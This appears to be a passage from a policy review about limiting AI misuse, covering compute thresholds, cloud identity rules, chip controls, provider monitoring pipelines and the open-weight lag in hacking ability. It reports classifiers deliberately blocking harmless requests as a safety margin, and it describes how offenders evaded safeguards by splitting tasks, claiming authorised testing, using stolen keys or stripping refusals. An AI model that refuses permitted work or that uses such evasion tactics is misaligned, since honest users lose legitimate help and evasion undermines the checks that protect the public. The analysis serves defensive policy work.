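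Companies can already close an account, and often do, but they cannot reliably block a particular model on rented chips without looking at the customer's code or data. Workload classification does not help, because a model that writes phishing emails and one that answers questions for a bank's customers can produce the same pattern of power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses a protected area of the chip, will eventually let customers prove specific facts about a job while keeping the rest private, but an attacker would have no reason to volunteer such proof.

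### What became of the American rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any training run of more than 10^26 operations. A run that size would have taken tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips, then among the best available, about three months. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks it showed that governments can run such a reporting system, though nobody tested whether it would catch a developer who lied. The European Union's AI Act still uses a compute threshold of 10^25 operations to decide which developers have additional duties.

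The rule for cloud companies began as a response to hacking. In 2020 the American government discovered that hackers linked to Russia had broken into its networks, partly by exploiting Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2021, shortly before leaving office, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that the work stalled after the industry objected, until Biden's order revived it and extended it to AI.

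The department published the resulting proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. It would require cloud companies to collect the names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses of foreign customers, and to identify the owners behind them. Companies would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer planned to train a large AI model, including how much compute the customer expected to use and how it protected its systems. The government could order a company to close the account of a malicious customer, or of one in a country with a history of sponsoring hackers.

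The proposal left the Commerce Secretary to determine later which models counted as large, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains. It also left unclear how a cloud company would check what a customer told it about safety tests or past security breaches. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, a response from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported checking customers' identities. But they advised the department to delay the AI reports until allies adopted similar rules. Otherwise a foreign developer could rent chips in another country.

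Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of 2024. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in a copy collected in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked the order behind the AI reports, though his own 2021 order had separately called for identity checks. The government has since kept changing its mind about chip controls. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 it dropped a draft rule requiring its approval for AI chip exports to any country. Its rules on remote access to chips are aimed at China.

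The identity checks in the 2024 proposal had no compute threshold, so they would have covered a foreign hacker who rented a single server. They would not have covered Americans, and a hacker with a convincing false identity could have passed them. The part about AI would have applied only to foreign customers who trained large models, which almost no small actors do.

### How little compute an attacker needs

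When a language model runs, it processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, known as the active parameters. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which gives a simple estimate:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Suppose an attacker uses a model with 32 billion active parameters to process 10 million tokens, or roughly 7 million English words. That takes about 2 × 32 billion × 10 million = 6.4 × 10^17 operations. The reporting threshold in Biden's order was 10^26 operations, about 160 million times as many. The estimate leaves out some of the work of handling long documents, but an attacker who used 1,000 times as much compute would still use less than 1/100,000 of the threshold.

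An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At a tenth of that speed, the attacker's whole job would take less than two hours of one chip's time. A large model may need several chips at once because it does not fit in one chip's memory, but renting them for an afternoon is an ordinary purchase.

A government could apply a much lower compute threshold to running models, but this would mostly catch ordinary users. A programmer who works with AI agents can use 10 million tokens in a few days, and a company that answers customers' questions with a chatbot can use far more. Officials would have to examine an enormous number of these users to find one attacker, and they could not tell from the amount of compute who was dangerous.

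### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner explains why compute controls can be useful for some purposes and useless for others. If the controls target the most advanced models of the day, a government can find the few organisations able to build them, because these models are expensive and their cost has been rising. If the controls target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, a model with that capability may be very expensive to build at first, but the cost falls every year while the capability remains just as dangerous. Preventing misuse by small actors requires targeting fixed capabilities.

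Toner imagines that scientists kept finding ways to make a bomb from less uranium, with less enrichment. At first governments could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough piece of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. This did not happen with nuclear weapons, but Toner thinks it is happening with AI, where a task that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful gaming laptop a couple of years later.

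The speed of this change matters a great deal. If an ability costs C₀ when it first appears and the cost falls by a factor of k each year, the cost after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ / k^t

The time it takes to fall to a given cost C is therefore log(C₀/C) / log(k). For an ability that costs $100 million at first, the results are:

| Years since the ability first appeared | Cost if k = 3 | Cost if k = 10 |
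|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $1 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $10,000 |
| 6 | $137,000 | $100 |
| 8.4 | $10,000 | Less than $1 |

The cost falls to $10,000, which a determined individual could pay, in 4 years if k is 10 and in 8.4 years if k is 3. The lowest figures in the table are calculations that assume the trend continues, not forecasts, since no trend of this kind continues forever.

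*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion review about controlling models after training, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability on the most demanding tests falls by roughly a factor of three a year. That supports the slower column. But this estimate covers only the number of operations, and chips are also getting cheaper, so the cost in dollars should fall somewhat faster. The decline could also speed up, particularly if AI accelerates research into better training methods.

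Few attackers would have to wait for training to become this cheap, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them without paying for the training. Epoch AI found an open-weight lag of six to seven months for cyber abilities, which is much shorter than either of these periods. The calculation matters most when every developer that can afford to train a model with a given ability has agreed not to publish the weights. As the cost falls, more developers can train such a model, so more of them have to keep the agreement.

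The fall in the compute needed for a given ability also makes it hard to choose a compute threshold. With k at 3, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years, so a threshold meant to catch that ability would have to fall by a factor of 81. But the compute used for the largest models has been doubling about every six months. If that continues, a threshold meant to catch only those models would have to rise by a factor of 256 over the same four years. One threshold cannot do both, and if it is lowered to keep catching the ability, it will cover more and more developers who pose no danger.

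Developers can also make a model more capable without more training by having it reason for longer, having it make many attempts and choosing the best one, or connecting it to other software. By Ansari's account, these methods might let a model trained with 10^24 operations do something that would otherwise take 10^26. Developers can also improve an existing model with a little more training, or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Each method weakens the link between the compute used in a training run and the harm someone can do with the model.

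Toner thinks export controls could realistically limit how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but she considers them useless for preventing someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

### Building controls into chips

If buyers cannot be trusted to follow the rules, chipmakers could build enforcement into the hardware. The nonproliferation plan relies on this for chips that leave the countries where they are allowed. Ansari finds that some proposals for hardware enforcement are much closer to working than others.

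Location checks, which time signals between a chip and trusted servers, are the most advanced. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A study that Ansari cites found that the method could work with software on existing kinds of chip and a network of several dozen servers, for less than $1 million over several years. The checks would help discover that a shipment meant for Malaysia had ended up in China, but they would not help against someone who attacks from a country where the chips are legal.

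Another proposal is to count the operations a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do something similar, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner may be able to tamper with them. A more secure version would put a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to check everything that goes in and out. If anyone tried to open the case, the chip would permanently disable itself.

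The most forceful proposal is an off-switch. One design spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across a chip. Each circuit needs regular coded licences, and if these stop coming, the circuits shut down essential parts of the chip. The circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Under a similar scheme, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 percent of its normal speed. Many countries would object to relying on chips that a foreign government could switch off. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to agree before a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

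Metering and off-switches are also years away. According to estimates that Ansari quotes, leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and the new chips would need about 4 more years to become widespread. That makes 5.5 to 8 years in total. With k at 3, an ability that costs $100 million at the start would cost about $240,000 after 5.5 years and about $15,000 after 8. The chips people already own would still lack the controls.

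A slower solution might be acceptable if it eventually stopped small actors, but counting operations has the same problem as a reporting threshold. A good gaming card can perform around 10^14 operations a second, so someone who plays a demanding game all evening may use about as many operations as the attacker who processed 10 million tokens. Nobody could tell the two apart from the count alone. An off-switch has a related weakness, because somebody has to know which chip to switch off.

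Some researchers have proposed limiting how fast chips can communicate, so that nobody can combine many of them into a training cluster. This would not stop anyone from running a finished model on a few chips. It may not stop training for long either, since start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections.

These controls look more useful for verifying agreements between governments. Toner is pessimistic about using them against terrorists but thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI. Such an agreement would cover large numbers of chips in data centres that inspectors could also visit. Ansari makes a similar argument and adds that the chips would only need to show when somebody has tried to tamper with them, rather than make tampering impossible.

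### Controlling how people run models

Governments could also regulate inference itself. Ansari reviews 20 ways to do this, including verifying users' identities, counting the tokens in each request, filtering answers, limiting how much one account can use, and cutting off an account or a whole model. Fifteen already exist in some form at major commercial providers, so a government could require them without waiting for new technology.

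They are also much better suited to controlling small actors than a training threshold is. Ansari considers 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few skills and resources, 6 against a moderately capable one, and only 3 against a user with a state's resources. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not test results, and they assume that the provider cooperates. They still suggest that rules for inference work best against small actors, whom controls on training miss.

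Rules about inference, however, threaten privacy more than rules about training do. A rule about training affects a few companies, while a rule about inference can affect everything people ask a model, including questions about their health or marriage. Ansari compares monitoring inference to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting, and finds it unclear how much of it existing privacy laws would allow. Counting tokens reveals little about a person, but providers have to read requests to recognise most kinds of misuse, and that reveals far more.

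When somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no provider to apply these measures. Some networks let people run a model jointly, with each computer doing part of the work, so no single company handles the whole request. Ansari's fallback in such cases is to control the chips. But to detect misuse on a private computer, a chip would have to monitor what the owner was doing, and governments would have to require such chips in ordinary computers to reach everyone. This is close to Toner's imaginary world in which inspectors have to check people's soil. The requirement would put hundreds of millions of people under surveillance, and attackers could avoid it by keeping an old computer.

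People who rent chips to run the largest open-weight models are easier to identify. A rental company could verify each customer's identity with little more trouble than it takes to open a bank account, and record which machines the customer used. This would seldom reveal an attack in advance, because the rental would look like thousands of others. But if investigators later traced an intrusion to one of those machines, they could start with the customer's name, unless the attacker had used a stolen identity or rented from a company in a country without such checks.

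## What providers can detect when a model runs on their servers

The provider of a hosted model, unlike a company that rents out chips, can read what its customers ask for. But the few who misuse the model are scattered among millions of customers, and a security engineer or a biologist might ask many of the same questions.

### From a new account to a ban

If someone opens a Claude account and asks Fable 5 for code that breaks into a hospital's appointment system, several safeguards are meant to stop them. Anthropic combines these because it does not expect any one of them to work perfectly.

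1. **Account checks.** Software compares the new account with what Anthropic knows about past offenders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean hacking group that opened four accounts in October 2024, using internet addresses and domains that other companies had already linked to North Korea. The software banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a request.
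2. **The model's refusal.** Anthropic trains Claude to turn down dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks.
3. **Classifiers.** Classifiers read the request and the answer during the conversation and can block either.
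4. **Later analysis.** Other software looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, which analyses conversations in bulk while protecting users' privacy, and hierarchical summarisation, which summarises individual conversations and then summarises the summaries.
5. **Human review.** Investigators read the suspicious activity and work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that does this, leads come from detection software, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources.
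6. **The ban.** Anthropic closes the accounts and uses what it has learned to improve the earlier steps.

The first three steps can stop the hospital request before the user gets an answer. Later analysis and human review are slower, but they can cover weeks of activity and may reveal that a series of harmless-looking questions belongs to one attack.

### What Fable's classifiers block

When Fable returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block, sorted into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

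| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware or spyware; sabotaging a water or power system; copying stolen data out of a victim's network | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system as part of an authorised test; writing code that exploits a flaw; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust |
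| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; studying how a piece of malware works | Allow |

The prohibited category also includes some legal activities. For example, security teams regularly practise evading antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks requests for help with this because it benefits attackers far more than defenders.

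Anthropic's rule for using Fable to find software flaws depends on what other models can do. If many widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable to find it too, because blocking the search would hinder defenders while attackers could use another model. Anthropic wants to block searches for very complex flaws that normally only top experts can find. Fewer flaws will fall into this group as other companies release better models.

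These classifiers do not cover ordinary fraud and scams. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some of the activities that they leave out.

A classifier in effect ranks requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and the provider chooses where blocking starts. If blocking started exactly where requests become dangerous, small errors in the ranking would let some dangerous ones through. Anthropic therefore deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests as well, which it calls the "safety margin". For example, Fable might refuse a network administrator's request to list the services running on a public website, although this is a common and mostly defensive task. The margin also limits weak jailbreaks, since someone who deceives the classifier only slightly may only get answers to the harmless requests in the margin.

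Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model and expected the false alarms to frustrate users. The classifier it added after the Amazon report in June 2026 caused even more false alarms, but Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders cannot judge whether the extra protection justified them. Anthropic reduced the harm of each false alarm by notifying the user and sending the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

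Some of Fable's safeguards were hidden at first. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguards on developing advanced language models visible. Attackers can learn less from a hidden safeguard, but honest users cannot complain about a block they don't know about.

Providers can also reduce false alarms after a launch. Anthropic later adjusted Fable's biology classifier so that it blocked many fewer harmless requests.

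### When somebody gets past a classifier

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, so it has to decide which ones are urgent. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable when it announced the model's return.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on four things:

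- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn about it

Anthropic illustrates the first with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before that would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

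Such a scale might have helped in June 2026, when the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon technique was. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, the technique would presumably have scored at or near zero. But the score would be only as reliable as the tests, so someone other than the company should run them.

### Why most warnings are false

A cloud company looking for frontier training runs would get mostly false warnings, and a provider looking for offenders has the same problem on a larger scale. Let p be the share of users who are offenders, s the share of offenders the detector flags, and f the share of innocent users it flags by mistake. Then:

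share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 - p)f)

Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are offenders. Its detector flags 99 percent of offenders and 0.1 percent of everyone else. The detector would then flag 990 offenders and about 100,000 innocent users, so only about 1 percent of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, it could flag only about one innocent user in 100,000.

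A provider can instead put flagged users through a second check and then human review. Suppose each stage catches 95 percent of the offenders who reach it and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent users.

| | Offenders under suspicion | Innocent users under suspicion | Share of suspects who are offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the first detector | 990 | About 100,000 | 1% |
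| After the second check | About 940 | About 1,000 | 48% |
| After human review | About 893 | About 10 | 99% |

The second check also makes human review practical. At two hours a case, reviewing everyone flagged by the first detector would take about 200,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 100 people. Two people could review the cases left after the second check in the same time.

These figures apply only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. A professional security tester sends suspicious-looking requests all day, and if one classifier wrongly flags them, a second classifier reading the same text probably would too. The second check therefore needs different evidence, such as the account's history or its links to accounts the provider has banned.

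Each stage also misses some offenders, and about 107 of the 1,000 go undetected in this example. A provider can limit the danger by blocking a suspected request for help with a pathogen at the first warning and reserving bans for cases flagged at every stage. A mistaken ban may deprive a small company of the tool it runs on, which is worse than wrongly denying an honest user one answer.

A provider should not ban someone for a single flag. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless requests, and its mistakes are independent, a programmer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

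### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse that describe several cases of people working alone. Google's January 2025 report on its Gemini models deals mainly with groups linked to governments, so it is less useful for judging how well monitoring works against small actors.

Providers detected some of the cases early. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who hid malware in a copy of a gaming tool and spread the work over many ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's automated search for abuse found the accounts anyway, and the company hosting the malicious program took it down. The malware had probably reached some victims, but OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely.

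Anthropic used Clio to find another Russian-speaking malware developer. Within two hours of Claude writing the code, copies of the malware had appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. That suggests the developer may already have been using the malware against victims. A ban days later would have come too late to stop the first attacks, though it could still have stopped the developer from improving it.

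In other cases, the provider detected the misuse only after most of the harm was done. In 2025 one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal had told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic found the operation through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which investigators search for misuse, and started building a classifier for this kind of activity only afterwards.

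A British criminal with little technical skill used Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025, and Anthropic reported in August that it had banned the account. The company did not say how it found the account or how many victims the buyers attacked.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French-speaking, politically motivated hacker who targeted 42 European parties, media organisations and other bodies that spring and got into at least 14 of them. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker also built a search engine in which people linked to the targeted political movement could be looked up by name. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, codes that let software use a customer's account, so its requests were mixed with those of the accounts'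 real owners.

Safeguards can limit what a person gets from a model before anyone notices them. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic discovered a researcher who had spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models had mostly provided clerical help. It does not claim that the researcher meant any harm.

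*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. About two-thirds of the users had sought help developing malware. The clearest sign of a dangerous user was asking for help to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but only 54 users did this. This sign also comes late, because the attacker has already broken in by then.

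### What the reports cannot show

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these reports, because they include only the offenders the company caught. Anthropic calls the cases in its 2026 report notable and novel, not typical. Guru and colleagues likewise chose accounts for which they had enough detail. In their study, the share of these accounts posing a medium or higher risk rose from 33 percent in the first half to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

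The amount of harm is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. OpenAI based its estimates mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and could not verify the figures. Scammers may exaggerate their earnings to impress a supervisor, and a provider does not learn about victims the scammers never mention.

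Outsiders sometimes find misuse that a provider has missed, as Fagerland did with the hackers who used Cairn. Anthropic learned from an independent researcher about a bot that wrote messages for romance scammers and had more than 10,000 users a month.

Discoveries like these could provide a rough estimate of the detection rate. Suppose outsiders find 20 people misusing a provider's model, and the provider had already banned 12 of them. That suggests the provider catches about 60 percent of misusers. The true figure would probably be lower, because people careless enough for outsiders to notice are also easier for the provider to catch. Providers could publish this comparison without revealing how their detectors work.

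### How offenders avoid detection

Some harmful work looks harmless even to an expert. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that could lead to new medicines or to weapons. The classifiers let nearly all of this work through, as intended, because they are meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably infer a person's intentions in work this technical.

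Offenders can also divide a harmful project into ordinary-looking tasks and spread them over several conversations, accounts or companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that offenders increasingly use more than one model. Each company then sees only some of the tasks, which may be too few to recognise the project. Analysing whole accounts helps with work that stays on one service, but not with work done elsewhere.

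A banned user may return or switch to another model. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in countries the company does not serve covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days and later changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. The operator ran an organised business with many customers, but a lone offender can switch to another chatbot with far less effort.

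The clearest example of offenders choosing the least watchful provider comes from Anthropic, which reports that Zhipu, a large Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities through distillation but gave up because of the safeguards. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Except for one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos. This may mean that the safeguards worked, that offenders went elsewhere, or that Anthropic missed some of them.

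Driving an offender to another service is still useful if the models there are less capable. The bird flu researcher could keep working, but with much less help. The benefit disappears once an equally capable model is available with weaker safeguards, so one careful company can prevent only some misuse if its competitors are careless.

A provider also cannot take back help it has already given. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the system ran on local computers with local models and kept working.

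### Checking who the user is

Verifying identities makes it harder for a banned person to return. It also helps the provider decide how seriously to take a flag, since p in the formula is much lower for a known member of a hospital's security team than for an anonymous account. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program that lets approved defenders do work its classifiers would otherwise block. After its biology cases, it concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through similar programmes for trusted users.

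But even a good identity check only shows who opened the account. The hacktivist used legitimate customers' keys, so checking those customers' passports would have made no difference. In another case, an account that appeared to belong to one user was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. Criminals have also tricked people into completing a genuine identity check and then taken over the verified session.

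A provider has to keep watching for signs that somebody else is using a verified account, such as a sudden change in location or in the kind of work. It can limit the burden of verification by asking for proof of identity only when a user wants access to a model's dangerous abilities.

### Sharing information between companies and countries

If offenders spread their work over several services, the companies can reconstruct it by sharing what they know, and they already do some of this. Anthropic stopped the North Korean group before its first request because Google and a security company, Silent Push, had reported the addresses it used. In 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese studio that was using Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, the studio used fake profiles to talk to at least 25,000 people. The studio used other companies' models for images and suggested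 replies, so Anthropic passed its findings to those companies.

Identifiers such as email and internet addresses are the easiest information to share, but also the easiest for an offender to change. Patterns of behaviour last longer, but describing them may reveal private conversations or help offenders who get hold of the description. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If every company bans anyone another company flags, a security consultant wrongly flagged by one classifier could lose access to all the leading models at once. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing only cases that a person has reviewed, and by treating another company's warning as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

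Sharing among American companies leaves out Chinese companies, whose models offenders can also use. Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common safeguards for cyber, chemical and biological requests. This would prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which offenders look for the least restrictive model in either country. The two governments would also exchange information about offenders, including sample prompts and patterns of behaviour. An emergency hotline would help if, for example, a criminal group made an attack on one country look as though it came from the other.

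The other participants in the dialogue broadly supported him but disagreed about what it would take. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution doubted that such measures would be enough while the two powers were using advanced technology against each other. Qi Haotian was more optimistic but wanted to start small, with similar basic safeguards in each country and limited technical exchanges between regulators. He would focus on specific dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or help with designing pathogens, and avoid rules that hold back poorer countries' development.

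Anthropic's 2026 report shows how little trust there is. It accuses Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers of copying Claude, and it describes Chinese police and security bodies using Claude to monitor dissidents. An American company that told Chinese developers how it detects misuse could help them avoid its controls. A government could also label a dissident a terrorist and ask for the person's conversations.

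The two countries could start by sharing less risky information. For instance, they could warn each other about a new jailbreak that gets models to help with pathogens, without naming any user or explaining how they found it. Both would benefit from fixing it, since an epidemic that started in one country would soon reach the other.

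## What can still be monitored once model weights are public

A provider that catches a customer writing ransomware on its hosted model can close the account, limit how many requests new accounts may send, and update its classifiers before the next customer tries. If it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to people who run downloaded copies, and it cannot see what they do or take the copies back. It can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the flawed one can keep it. They can also remove the model's built-in refusals with a small number of harmful training examples, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

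Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote that framework with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models and publishes model weights itself.

Once a model's weights are public, other organisations, such as the websites that distribute the model and the companies that run it for customers, can still watch for misuse. How long they have to prepare depends on the open-weight lag, the time it takes open-weight models to match the capabilities of the best closed models.

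### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests, finding the first closed model that scored about as well as the best open one, and counting the months between their release dates.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, or four months. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag of any single model is harder to measure. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. By those scores, Kimi was at least five months behind. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi runs from about 148 to 159,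 which includes the score of GPT-5.5, one of the best closed models at the time.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking a program apart to see how it works. A data analyst could do the easiest, while the hardest normally require more than ten years' experience in security. The second was a cyber range, a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. To complete the range, called "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

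GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the range it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the range than a seven-month-old model that had never been among the best at hacking. A real break-in resembles the range more than the short tasks, but AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks and because a model may get stuck through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

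| Measured by | Published | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026, from tests of models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026, from tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026, from the score of GLM-5.3 on a separate cyber index | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

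The figures differ partly because open-weight models do not catch up in every skill at the same speed. For example, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The lag also grows each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops suddenly, so a single measurement can differ from an average over several months.

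Open-weight models may be further behind in hacking because of how some developers train them. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. It scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any command on the victim's computer, while the best models produced 20 on average (NIST).

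The Decoder suggests that distillation explains this gap. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, the training data would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block it. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they saw abilities that ordinary customers cannot use. This explanation is speculative because it depends on what was in Moonshot's training data, but if it is right, monitoring hosted models also slows the spread of dangerous abilities to open-weight models.

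### The December 2026 test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight models have become better at hacking since then. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It built the model by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. On 8 December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June to a small group of vetted partners. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Moonshot's model as the first open-weight model to reach this level.

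AISI gave both models the same set of hacking tools and cut them off from the internet. It disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi as Moonshot offered it to customers, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. The first network, Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security advice, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker ways of logging in disabled. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

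| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed it in 2 of 10 |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Completed it once | Came close |
| Zero Energy, the hardest | Did not complete it | Did not complete it |

These numbers are too small to show that Kimi is better, because a model with a true success rate of 25 percent would score either two or three out of ten about half the time. But they make it unlikely that Kimi is far behind Mythos 5 on networks like these.

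Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and each of those cost about the same, an attacker would spend around $140 per success on Doing Life. Almost anyone could afford either amount. The simulated networks had no staff to notice an intruder and respond, as a real company might, so AISI cautions that success on them does not prove a model could break into a well-defended organisation.

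The result is surprising because Moonshot had tried to make the model less dangerous. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. But writing an exploit for a newly discovered flaw is a different skill from moving through a network using known weaknesses, so Moonshot may have reduced only the first. Someone with the weights could also try to restore that skill through further training.

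Closed models had also improved by December, and AISI thinks the gap has broadly held. It had reported a week earlier that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed Zero Energy. But a model can trail in hacking and still lead on general tests. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that, at its launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

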